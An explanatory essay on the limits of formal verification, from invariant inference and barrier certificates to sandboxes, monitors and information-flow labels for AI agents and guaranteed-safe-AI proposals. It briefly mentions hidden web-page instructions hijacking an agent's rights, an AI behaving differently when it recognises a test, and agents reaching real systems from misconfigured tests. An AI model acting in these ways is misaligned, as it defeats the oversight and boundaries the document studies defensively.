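An invariant can be short and still be too hard for a search to find. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) studies algorithms that learn about a system only through one-step queries. In each query, the algorithm chooses formulas α and β and checks whether every step from a state satisfying α ends in a state satisfying β. IC3 works this way, whatever rule it uses to generalise.

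The hard systems have two k-bit counters, y and x, and three one-bit flags, for a total of 2k + 3 state variables. The transition relation contains a formula φ(y, x). For each value of y in turn, the system runs x through all its values and records whether φ was ever false. The system is safe exactly when some y makes φ true for every x. If v is the first such y, the main conditions in the invariant are that y is at most v until the system has finished with v, and that no failure has occurred at v. This takes at most 2k + 1 clauses.

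Finding it can take 2^k queries. When the solver answers a query with a counterexample, the algorithm learns the value of φ for only one pair (y, x). After fewer than 2^k such answers, there is some y about which it has learnt nothing, so φ could be true for that y and every x. But for every y there is also some x that it hasn't learnt about, so φ could be false at least once for every y. The system is safe in one case and unsafe in the other, and the algorithm can't tell which. (Feldman and colleagues choose φ so that a query has no counterexample only if the earlier answers already imply this, which means such answers add nothing.)

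With k = 64, a system of 131 state variables has an invariant of at most 129 clauses, but some choices of φ force the algorithm to make at least 2^64 queries. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between queries.

The bound doesn't cover methods that read the design, such as a language model that sees the source code. But Feldman and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a short invariant exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. So unless standard complexity assumptions are false, reading the design can't be enough in every case, even with a SAT solver that answers instantly. The difficulty comes from φ, which can be any formula, while the counters only step through its inputs.

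Regular systems can be much easier. Feldman and colleagues also describe a relative of the counter that adds 2. An n-bit number starts at 0, each step adds any even amount, and n fixed bits determine which position holds the number's lowest bit. The invariant has n clauses, which require the lowest bit to be 0 in whichever position holds it. A simple version of IC3 finds them in about n² queries, or roughly 4,000 for 64 bits. Any method that only tests complete candidate invariants needs exponentially many attempts on a class of systems that includes this one. IC3 needs fewer because it can check whether a single clause holds after one step from the start.

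Researchers have proved few such upper limits. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (Feldman and Shoham, 2022) gives one for a method related to interpolation. It applies when the invariant is short both as a list of clauses and as a list of cubes, and the system meets certain conditions on its reachable states. For IC3 itself, *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) offers a partial explanation: the algorithm in effect explores a simplified version of the system, which may need far fewer steps to reach all its reachable states. No one has yet proved that IC3 is efficient on any broad class of realistic designs.

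### Short in which language?

Luka and Vizel (2025), in *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution*, discuss a buffer allocator from the 2019 competition. Users request cells and free them in any order. One bit per cell shows whether that cell is busy, and a counter holds the number of busy cells. The property is that the counter stays between 0 and the number of cells.

In a language with addition, one line can state the invariant that the counter equals the number of busy bits. If the invariant is written as clauses over single bits, its size grows exponentially with the number of cells. With 16 cells, IC3 needed almost an hour and more than 65,000 clauses.

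A short argument explains that number. The invariant must exclude every state in which the counter is one too low. With four busy cells and a count of 3, for example, freeing all four cells would take the counter below 0. There is one such state for each of the 65,535 patterns with at least one busy cell, and no clause can exclude two of them. For example, a clause that excluded both "cells 1 and 2 busy, count 1" and "cells 1 and 3 busy, count 1" couldn't mention cells 2 or 3, so it would also exclude "only cell 1 busy, count 1", which the buffer can reach. The same thing happens with every other pair.

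The cells and the counter together have only 21 state variables, so the design has about two million possible states, which a program could list in about a second. IC3 therefore struggled with a design that is easy to check by brute force.

Luka and Vizel let IC3 define new variables as it runs. If it has learnt the clauses (a ∨ b ∨ c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), it can define x to be true when exactly one of a and b is true, and replace both clauses with (x ∨ c). With these definitions, the buffer proof took ten minutes and about 5,000 clauses. On 959 problems from three years of competitions, the new program solved 660 and ordinary IC3 solved 639. The gain is modest, partly because there is no theory of which definitions will help, so the program looks for three fixed patterns.

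### Multipliers: when one step is too hard

A system with no state variables can still be hard to verify. Suppose a circuit with no registers multiplies two 1,024-bit inputs, each greater than 1, and raises an alarm if the product equals a fixed number N. The safety property is that the alarm never sounds. If N is the product of two secret primes, as in RSA encryption, the property is false, but finding inputs that violate it means factoring N, and RSA's security depends on that being infeasible. If N is prime, the property is true. Number theory has fast tests for primes, but a SAT solver given only the gates can't use them.

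Multiplication causes trouble in ordinary chip verification too. In 1991 Randal Bryant proved that a binary decision diagram for the middle output bit of a multiplier grows exponentially with the width of the inputs, whatever the order of the variables. SAT solvers struggle to show that two differently built multipliers agree, even at widths well below 64 bits. CIll's failures on real arithmetic are another example. But programs that treat each gate as a polynomial equation have verified some standard multipliers of more than 1,000 bits, because the equations expose the sums the gates compute.

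### Kinds of structure and what they save

| Structure | What it means | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variables | Some variables can't affect the property | The proof can ignore them |
| Locality | Each step changes few variables, and each fact mentions few | Most steps obviously preserve most facts |
| Symmetry | Components are interchangeable | A proof about one or two components covers all of them |
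| Data independence | The system copies values without computing on them | The width of the values no longer matters |
| Interfaces designed for proof | Calls leave searches and long loops to unverified code | The proof needs fewer loop invariants |

A memory of 1,000 slots, each 64 bits wide, shows how these savings combine. It has 64,000 state variables, and the property to prove is that reading a slot returns the last value written to it.

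The memory treats all 64 bit positions the same way, and no position affects another. If the property holds for a memory one bit wide, it therefore holds for the full width, which leaves 1,000 variables. The slots are also interchangeable, so a proof about slot 5 covers all the others. Writing to another slot doesn't change slot 5, so the proof can ignore the other 999.

To state the property, we add a register that stores the last bit written to slot 5. The invariant is that the slot and this register hold the same bit. A write to slot 5 updates both, and no other operation changes either. The proof therefore involves two bits instead of 64,000, apart from each write's address and new value.

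Small changes to the design would undo some of these savings. If the memory corrected errors by combining the bits of a word, the bit positions would no longer be independent. If it kept a checksum over all the slots and the property concerned that checksum, a write to any slot would matter.

### Larger systems still cost more

The number of state variables is a poor measure of verification effort, but other kinds of size matter. The transition relation gets longer as a design gains features, and each SAT query has to include the part that affects the lemma being checked. More features also mean a longer specification, and proof effort for kernels can grow roughly with the square of the specification's length.

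Splitting a system into parts can limit this growth. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, device drivers and most other components run as separate processes, many with fewer than 500 lines of code. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify such components one at a time, since seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. But proving that the components work correctly together takes extra effort.

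### The same question in control engineering

Engineers who verify cars, drones and robot arms face a similar problem, with real numbers instead of bits. A car's state might consist of its position, speed and heading, and the number of such variables is the system's dimension. Some methods in this field list states and others describe them, so it is easy to compare how much computation each approach needs.

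Hamilton–Jacobi reachability lists states by laying a grid over all the possible ones. It then works backwards in time from the unsafe states to find the grid points from which a controller can still avoid them. The method handles very general dynamics, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points along each axis, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts 10,201 points in two dimensions and more than 10^12 in six. Storing one number per point in six dimensions would take several terabytes. Three robot joints already need six variables, a position and a velocity for each.

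*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a computation for a six-dimensional vehicle model took more than 115 hours, even on a coarser grid. That grid was too coarse to be accurate, and the vehicle crashed before finishing a three-lap trial.

Some systems also switch between modes, such as the gears of a car. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the computation needed for the grid method grows only with the square of the number of modes. But a system with n independent on/off switches has 2^n modes, so discrete variables can also make the computation grow exponentially.

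Structure helps even here. If a six-dimensional system consists of two independent groups of three variables, two grids with about two million points in total can replace one grid with a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a large body of work exploits system structure to reduce the computation needed.

### Barrier certificates

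A barrier certificate describes a safe region with a formula. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

1. B is at least 0 in every initial state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is exactly 0, the system's motion makes it increase.

For the system to become unsafe, B would have to drop from 0 to below 0, but whenever B is 0 the motion increases it. "B is at least 0" is therefore an inductive invariant, and the three conditions play the same roles as those for circuits.

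For example, suppose that each of n variables decays towards 0 according to dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ. The system starts within distance 0.5 of the origin, and every state more than distance 2 away is unsafe. The function B = 1 − (x₁² + … + xₙ²) is a barrier certificate. It is at least 0.75 at the start and below −3 in every unsafe state. Where B = 0, the squares add up to 1, so B increases at rate 2. The same function works for every n, whereas a grid with 101 points per axis would have more than 10^200 points for n = 100.

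This system is easy because its variables don't affect one another. In general, people have to search for B. One common method, sum-of-squares programming, tries polynomials and proves that an expression can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 210 coefficients in six variables and 10,626 in 20. For a fixed degree, this number grows as a power of the number of variables. That is much slower than the growth of a grid, but the search still takes a lot of computation.

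*SCORE* (2026) tested how far such methods scale on linear systems in which every variable affects every other, looking for starting states from which the system settles down. With a ten-minute limit, sum-of-squares programming failed at 20 dimensions, while a statistical method handled 500 but gave only a probabilistic guarantee, not a proof. Neither method relies on the systems being linear. For a linear system, solving a single matrix equation shows whether it settles down, and this takes seconds for 500 variables, so the limit of 20 comes from sum-of-squares programming rather than from the systems.

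Other work builds a certificate from parts. In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), each subsystem gets its own function, and the sum of these functions is a certificate for the whole system if the subsystems' effects on one another satisfy a certain condition. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses a similar method because designing one certificate directly for a whole network takes too much computation. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) extends the idea to networks of infinitely many subsystems. These networks have infinite dimension, so dimension alone can't rule out a proof.

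As with circuits, a certificate can exist without anyone being able to find it. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, a system with random disturbances that runs for a limited time has a polynomial certificate whenever it is safe by some margin. But that polynomial can have too many coefficients to find. In 20 variables, a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 10,626 coefficients, and one of degree 8 has up to about 3.1 million. The paper leaves efficient search to future work.

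### Who chose the systems?

The solved cases are not a fair sample of all systems. The designers of seL4 and Hyperkernel shaped their kernels to make the proofs easier. Engineers also tend to publish their successes, and they choose properties they believe are true, often because they already have an informal reason that frequently supplies most of an invariant. These successes show that large state spaces can be manageable, but not how often they are.

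Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) document this problem in control engineering. For *LLM2Cert*, they collected 233 test problems for barrier certificates and related functions from earlier papers. Most were low-dimensional polynomial systems, and the researchers argue that the limits of existing solvers had shaped this choice. Of the 29 problems with at least five dimensions, only seven remained after they removed duplicates, near-duplicates and problems outside their scope.

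They then added 25 problems, many with more dimensions or stronger interactions between variables. In their system, a language model proposes a certificate, and SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean check it. The system solved 66 of the 80 older problems and 8 of the 14 that they built from scratch. With SMT solvers alone, it solved 53 of the older problems and one of the 14. A solver's record on problems that suit it can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on others.

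The same study offers some evidence that the form of a system matters. Cao and colleagues gave the 81 certificates that their system had proved to SMT solvers alone. The solvers confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for systems with other functions, such as cosines. Raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition confirmed just one more. One of the difficult cases has only two dimensions, and its candidate barrier is a circle. The condition on that circle contains a cosine, and the solver couldn't settle it within 30 seconds. Lean accepted a short proof that used the fact that a cosine is never less than −1.

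The claim that structure sets the limit is circular if "structure" just means whatever makes a proof possible. It is informative only if people can recognise structure before they attempt the proof. An engineer can recognise some kinds without knowing any invariant, for example by seeing that memory slots are interchangeable or that a circuit only copies its data. If structure sets the limit, adding more slots should barely change the effort of the proof, and Hyperkernel's checking time barely changed when its developers added memory pages. For other systems, such as the hard class built by Feldman and colleagues, nobody can see a short invariant in advance even when one exists.

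### What form of the claim survives?

The number of state variables sets only an upper limit on how hard a proof can be. With 20 or 30 bits, a program can list every state, however irregular the system is. Beyond that, the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. No known method works on the 128-bit encryption register, while a 64,000-bit memory needs an invariant about only two of its bits.

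The effort a proof takes depends less on the number of state variables than on the length of the invariant, the difficulty of checking one step, and how much of the system each fact involves. These often grow as a system gains features, so large systems are usually harder to verify, but they need not grow when the same system gets more memory or wider registers. They also depend on the language used to write the invariant. A lemma that takes one line in a language with addition can take 65,000 clauses in one without it, and a better language can make a hard problem easy without changing the system.

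Nobody has measured how common helpful structure is in systems that weren't built or chosen for proof. A useful test would draw such systems at random, record beforehand which regularities engineers can see in them, and then compare how proof effort increases as each system grows. Until then, a million state variables is no reason to give up on a proof, and a successful proof about one large system is weak evidence that the next one will succeed.

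## Do the environments of AI agents have comparable structure?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Parts of its environment resemble chips and kernels. People can write down the states and check the steps of the sandbox around the agent, the software that checks its permissions, and a database with a fixed set of operations. This is mostly not possible for other companies' web services, humans or physical machines, so a proof can usually cover only the boundary between them and the agent.

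Five questions help to sort the parts:

1. State: can people write down its state?
2. Steps: does every change pass through a known step? If something can change the state in a way that the transition relation leaves out, as a Rowhammer bit flip does, checking every known step isn't enough.
3. Bad states: can people define the bad states in terms of that state?
4. Other actors: is there a limit on what everyone else can do to it? The limit can be generous. seL4's proof lets user programs do anything they like to the memory they have access to.
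5. Redesign: may the builder change it to suit the proof, as the designers of seL4 and Hyperkernel did?

### Sandboxes and kernels

A sandbox confines a program to certain files, memory and network connections. If the sandbox runs on seL4, the answer to all five questions is yes, subject to the proof's assumptions about hardware, assembly and start-up code.

An agent that needs Linux can run in a virtual machine on seL4. According to Heiser, each virtual machine has its own monitor, a program that manages it and runs as an ordinary process. An agent that broke out of Linux and took over the monitor would still be inside the same sandbox. Heiser also describes a layout in which several untrusted components each have a channel to one trusted component but none to each other, so everything they exchange passes through the trusted component, which can act as a firewall. In a system for agents,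 this component could be the only way to the network.

At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to try to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded.

Most agents, however, run in containers or virtual machines on ordinary Linux, not on seL4. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published a call for cybersecurity proposals in May 2026, and *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists sandboxing, container runtimes and hypervisors among the components for which the agency wants machine-checked proofs. The sandboxes in common use have comparable structure, but most of the proofs for them don't exist.

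### Permission checks

A policy engine applies written rules to determine whether a requested action is allowed, such as an agent deleting a file. Its state is small, consisting of the rules and some facts about users and files.

The developers at Amazon who created the open-source policy language Cedar defined its meaning in the proof assistant Lean. They proved, for example, that a request succeeds only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust. The developers compare its answers with those of the Lean version on large numbers of random requests, which can reveal differences but can't prove that there are none.

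Even a perfect engine only applies the rules people write, and those rules can use only recorded facts. A rule against deleting files marked as production data works if the files are marked correctly, but a rule against doing any damage doesn't work, because nothing in the state records damage.

The way a system grants rights also matters. Suppose an agent may write to the payroll folder because it prepares payslips. A colleague without that right asks the agent to save a report there, under the name of an existing payroll file. If the system keeps a list of who may write to each file, the agent is on the list, so the write succeeds and overwrites the payroll file. Heiser calls this a "confused deputy" attack and says that all mainstream operating systems are vulnerable to it. With capabilities, the colleague would have to give the agent a capability for the destination file, and would have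 none for the payroll file. Instructions hidden in a web page exploit an agent in much the same way, because the agent carries them out with its own rights.

### Databases

A database holds its state in tables. If an agent can only call fixed operations, such as "transfer an amount between two accounts", each operation is one step. People can then prove that every operation leaves the total of all balances unchanged and never makes a balance negative. If the agent can write its own queries, only the rules that the database itself enforces are guaranteed to hold.

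Other users are harder to handle. Suppose a rule requires at least one of two backup copies to exist, and two agents clean up storage at the same moment. Each finds both copies listed and deletes a different one, so no backup is left, although either deletion alone would have preserved the rule. Many databases allow this by default, but they also offer a stricter setting, serializable isolation, under which simultaneous operations have the same effect as if they had run one after another. With that setting, a proof that each operation preserves the rule covers all the users together.

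Verified storage systems exist. IronFleet and Chapar, for example, both include key-value stores, which are simple databases.

### Other people's web services

An agent's builder can't see the state of another company's service, doesn't know how that state can change and can't redesign the service. The company may also change the service at any time. An ordinary request might trigger an unknown bug on the company's server, and a proof about the agent's own software can't rule that out without a model of the server's code.

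The builder controls which addresses the agent can contact and what data it can send to them. Sometimes people can also prove properties of the channel. Google DeepMind verified parts of the Signal messaging protocol but not the whole app, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Such a proof covers how a message travels but not what the recipient does with it.

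### People

Nobody can write down the state of a person, and many of the bad outcomes have no clear definition. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it in the wrong context, so the photograph alone doesn't determine whether it is misleading.

A proof can still cover what people do through a system. For example, payment software can preserve the invariant that no payment above £1,000 is made without two recorded approvals, because this is a statement about records. The records don't show whether the approvers understood what they approved. A proof can also treat people as free to do anything, but then it must count any information a person sees as having left the system.

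### Physical equipment

Engineers can write down a machine's position and speed and can usually define its bad states, such as a collision. But their equations and measurements are only approximate.

One common design, which Nora Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The guarantee covers their combined behaviour, so it doesn't require a proof about the AI itself. Suppose an AI drives a warehouse vehicle at v metres per second towards a wall d metres away, and the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s². Stopping takes v²/10 metres, so the vehicle can stop in time as long as v² ≤ 10d.

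That condition is an inductive invariant while the brakes are on, because v² and 10d then shrink at the same rate. The monitor has to ensure that the condition always holds. Ten times a second, it calculates the vehicle's position and speed a tenth of a second later if the AI accelerated as hard as possible, at 2 m/s². At 10 metres and 9 m/s, the vehicle could be 9.09 metres away at 9.2 m/s. The AI keeps control because v² would be 84.6, which is less than 10d, at 90.9. At 10 metres and 9.5 m/s, the vehicle could be 9.04 metres away at 9.7 m/s. The backup controller brakes now because v² would be 94.1, which is more than 10d, at 90.4.

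The argument works for any AI, however badly it drives, but it fails on a wet floor. If the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², stopping from 9 m/s takes 13.5 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall without the monitor reporting a problem.

Larger physical systems often lack such guarantees. Electricity grid operators, for example, have held back from using several learning agents together because nobody could guarantee that the agents would be safe, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

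### The answers together

| Part of the environment | Can people write down its state? | Is every change a known step? | Can people define the bad states? | Are others' effects bounded? | May the builder redesign it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and kernel | Yes | Yes, apart from hardware faults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proofs of seL4 and of SeKVM's core |
| Policy engine | Yes | Yes, if no request can bypass it | Only in terms of recorded facts | Yes, if few people can edit the rules | Yes | Cedar's proofs in Lean |
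| Database with fixed operations | Yes | Yes, if nobody has direct access | Yes, for rules about records | Yes, with serializable isolation | Usually | Verified key-value stores in IronFleet and Chapar |
| Other companies' web services | No | No | Rarely | No | No | Proofs about channels, such as parts of Signal's protocol |
| People | No | No | Rarely | No | No | Proofs only about records, such as approvals |
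| Physical equipment | Approximately | Approximately | Often | Within assumed limits | Partly | Barrier certificates, mostly for small systems |

An agent usually deals with several of these at once, and proofs about the parts don't amount to a proof about the whole. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, writes that each component of critical infrastructure may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

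### Keeping confidential files inside

A small example shows how a proof about an agent's environment might work and what its limits would be. In each session, an agent can read and write files and send messages to people outside the company. Some files are confidential, and their contents must not leave the company.

The obvious rule is that a session that has read a confidential file can't send anything outside. The system keeps a list of confidential files and flags any session that reads one. This rule isn't enough:

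1. Session A reads the confidential file `plan.txt`, and the system flags A.
2. A writes a copy of the text to `notes.txt`, which is not on the list.
3. Session B, which has no flag, reads `notes.txt`.
4. B sends the text outside.

The system enforced its rule at every step, but the company needed every session holding confidential text to have a flag. That property holds after step 2 and fails after step 3, so the state after step 2 is a counterexample to induction. Unlike the counter's state 5, this state is reachable, so no stronger invariant can exclude it, and the builder has to change the system.

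The remedy is to put labels on files as well as sessions. The confidential files have labels from the start, sessions begin empty, and nobody removes a label. The steps become:

- Read: if the file has a label, the session gets one.
- Write: if the session has a label, the file gets one.
- Send: only a session without a label may send.

The invariant now consists of two facts. Every session that holds confidential text has a label, and every file that holds confidential text has a label.

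Both facts are true at the start. When a session reads a file, any confidential text it gains came from that file. By the fact about files, the file had a label, so the session now has one too. When a session writes to a file, any confidential text the file gains came from the session. By the fact about sessions, the session had a label, so the file now has one too. Sending a message doesn't change any session or file. A session that sends has no label, so it holds no confidential text, and neither does the message.

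As in Bradley's program with two numbers, neither fact is inductive alone. The argument about reading needs the fact about files, and the argument about writing needs the fact about sessions.

With 1,000 sessions and a million files, there are 1,001,000 labels and so 2^1,001,000 combinations, but the argument about each step still involves only one session and one file. This system has the same locality and symmetry that made the 64,000-bit memory easy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules of this kind for American military computers in the 1970s.

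### A leak that the invariant permits

The two facts can be true throughout a run that still leaks a secret. Suppose A has a label and knows the answer to a confidential yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, A writes something to the unlabelled file `x.txt`, and if it is no, A does nothing. B then reads `x.txt` and tries to send the word "hello".

If A wrote to the file, the file has a label, so B gets a label too and can't send its message. If A did nothing, the message goes out. An outsider who knows the plan learns the answer from whether "hello" arrives, even though no message contains confidential text. Using 100 files would reveal 100 answers.

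The invariant tracks copies of text within a single run. To rule out this leak, a proof has to show that two runs differing only in the secret look the same from outside. Fan and colleagues' check of two copies of a controller has this form, and so does seL4's confidentiality theorem.

A stricter write rule closes this leak. Files keep the label they were created with, and a session with a label can't write to a file without one. A then can't change anything that B can read while B has no label. File names, sizes and existence must also count as content, or A could signal to B by creating a file with a particular name.

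### What the labels miss

A person can read a confidential report on the screen and type it into a new session. That session then holds confidential text without a label, which violates the invariant. The proof is still correct for its model, but the model does not include typing. The builder could add typing as a step and label people as well, but then an employee who had read one confidential file could not type anything into an ordinary session.

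Labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if someone pastes a confidential paragraph into an ordinary file before the agent runs. The model also has to treat every way data can leave as a send. A web search transmits the search terms, and loading an image from a web address transmits the address, which can contain text. Any agent memory that lasts between sessions has to count as a file.

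### What the labels cost

Suppose that 1% of a company's files have labels, and each session reads 50 files at random. About 60% of sessions (0.99^50) will read no labelled file. The other 40% can't send anything, and most of them probably didn't need the labelled file they read.

If labels spread through writing, more sessions lose the right to send over time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files have labels at the start and each session also writes to one random file. After 1,000 sessions, about 9% of the files have labels, and 99% of new sessions lose the right to send. Labels would still spread in practice, though less evenly, because real sessions don't choose files at random. The stricter write rule stops the spread, but a session that has read a labelled file can then no longer update any of the ordinary files that colleagues share.

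Builders can reduce this drawback by giving each task its own session and only the files it needs. They can also add a release step, in which a person or a small checked program removes the label from one piece of text. The theorem is then that confidential text leaves only through the release step. If a program releases only the number of unpaid invoices, and that number is always below 1,000, each release reveals at most ten bits. The guarantee is much weaker if a person approves 200 releases a day, and the proof holds whether those approvals are careful or careless.

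### Proposals to model the wider world

Some researchers want to extend proofs well beyond the top half of the table. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the strongest tool people have for controlling advanced AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In their proposal, each program comes with a proof that it meets the required specification, and hardware runs the program only after checking that proof.

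They apply this to an attack with an engineered virus. An AI for designing molecules would release only designs that it had proved safe for humans. Computer chips would not run uncertified AI, and DNA synthesis machines and the drones that might spread the virus would not operate without a safety proof. A gap at one stage would not be enough for the attack to succeed, because every other stage would still require a proof.

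*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) presents a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in that model. The model, specification and certificate correspond respectively to the transition relation, safety property and invariant used for circuits. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough, because an adversary may find inputs that the testers missed, and an AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

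Their specifications can be limits on a probability, and a certificate for such a limit works much like an invariant. Suppose a process has a danger level between 0 and 10, and ends safely at 0 or in disaster at 10. At every step in between, the level falls by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3. Let the score of level x be 2^x/1,024, so the score at level 10 is 1. Each step halves the score with probability 2/3 and doubles it with probability 1/3, so on average the score stays the same. If a score is never negative and never rises on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. A process that starts at level 3 has a score of 8/1,024, so its probability of disaster is at most 0.8%. The exact probability is about 0.7%.

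Ammann wants AI systems to search for certificates of this kind, called supermartingales, among others. But the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 come from the world model. If the real chances were even, a process starting at level 3 would end in disaster 30% of the time, even though the certificate would still be valid for the model.

The framework allows for this to some extent. A world model can include both ordinary probabilities and what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown and the model has to cover a range of them. If the chance of a rise could be anything up to 1/2, the certificate above would fail and a verifier would have to report a much weaker limit. A limit from a cautious model therefore avoids overstating what is known, but it may be too weak to be useful.

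### The critics and the replies

Critics with engineering backgrounds object first that proofs are about symbols rather than physical systems. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, and a proof that a car won't crash would be very valuable, but no car comes with one. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used automatic property checking on the digital design of its navigation system, but their result covered the design's logic, not the landing.

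Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems so that proofs are possible. The histories of seL4 and Hyperkernel support him for software. He also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens under everyday conditions, and that engineers have precise models and design rules in every field. Other critics answer that those models are local approximations. Engineers choose different simplifications for friction, fluids and semiconductors, fit them to measurements, and add large safety margins to cover what the models leave out. They don't derive bridge designs from particle physics, and the known theory doesn't establish which approximation will hold in a new situation.

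Biology is the hardest case for the proposals. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on human bodies. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that such predictions would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from data.

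A modest version of the proposal is easier to defend. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that matches a list of known pathogens, and people could prove that its software applies the list correctly. Making a listed sequence is a bad state that can be defined, unlike "harmful to humans", but the list would miss a new virus.

Critics also ask how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A buyer would have to compare the machine's circuits with the proof, and a chatbot's user cannot inspect the computer it runs on. Ammann treats this as an open problem. She suggests that cryptographic methods and hardware that can attest to what it is running may help, but says people still have to adapt them to the task.

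Both sides agree that AI will make proofs easier to produce, and tests on Verus and seL4 already suggest this. The critics reply that the models and specifications are the bottleneck, and that if only a very advanced AI can write them, the safeguards will arrive after the danger. Tegmark and Omohundro raised a similar concern in their own paper, that turning a system's knowledge into code may need a human-level AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method extracted the algorithm a neural network had learnt for adding numbers, rewrote it in Python and used Dafny to prove it correct for all numbers.

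Omohundro has since narrowed his stated aim to making software, cryptography and hardware secure against attacks by AI. He doesn't claim that people could prove a human-like AI always behaves well. When one critic pointed out that a hostile AI could then build its own equipment elsewhere, Omohundro accepted the problem. His long-term design needs all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he regards the time before that exists as the most dangerous. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software, but says that it can't replace other work on AI safety and that developers who limited themselves to it would lose out to competitors.

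In his talk, Tegmark proposes dealing with the competition by making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative limit on its risks, as it is illegal to sell medicines without one. The rules that governments are writing require much less. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027, and June Andronick of Proofcraft reported at the seL4 Summit that the draft standard for operating systems now accepts formal verification of correctness, integrity and confidentiality as a way to reduce security risks. Otherwise, the developers of a verified kernel would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as the output of a tool that looks for memory errors.

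### What ARIA is trying now

The largest public attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has moved away from the physical world. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' work against a world model before anyone used it in areas such as energy grids or clinical trials. He hoped that working examples would persuade governments to let powerful AI operate only behind gatekeepers.

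In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million set aside for training the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every recent leading model had exceeded his expectations, so most of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI had advanced faster than projected and the programme could no longer assume that developers would keep risky models from the public. Projects already under way continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

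Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her May 2026 plan moves the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. She now thinks an international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead. The plan starts with cybersecurity and will extend to physical systems such as transport and energy as the tools improve.

ARIA's argument for starting there closely matches the first rows of the table. Its call defines "pure cyber" as attacks that work only by "sending bits through wires", which excludes deceiving people, tampering with suppliers, physical side channels and misconfigured systems. The possible behaviours of code are bounded and people can in principle describe them, so if they prove that the code stays within its specification, an attacker has nothing left to find. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40%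 of the cost of cyberattacks, so even if this work succeeded completely, other defences would have to deal with most of the damage.

Misconfiguration matters for AI agents in particular. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that developers including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents in 2026. In some cases agents reached real systems from misconfigured tests, which shows that a boundary people assume but haven't checked may not exist.

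The call offers £20 million. Three to six teams are to build security components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, an independent team gets one week to try to break what they have built. ARIA says it wants the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions around a proof may fail in use. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still described the call as open in November 2026, and ARIA had not announced which teams it would fund.
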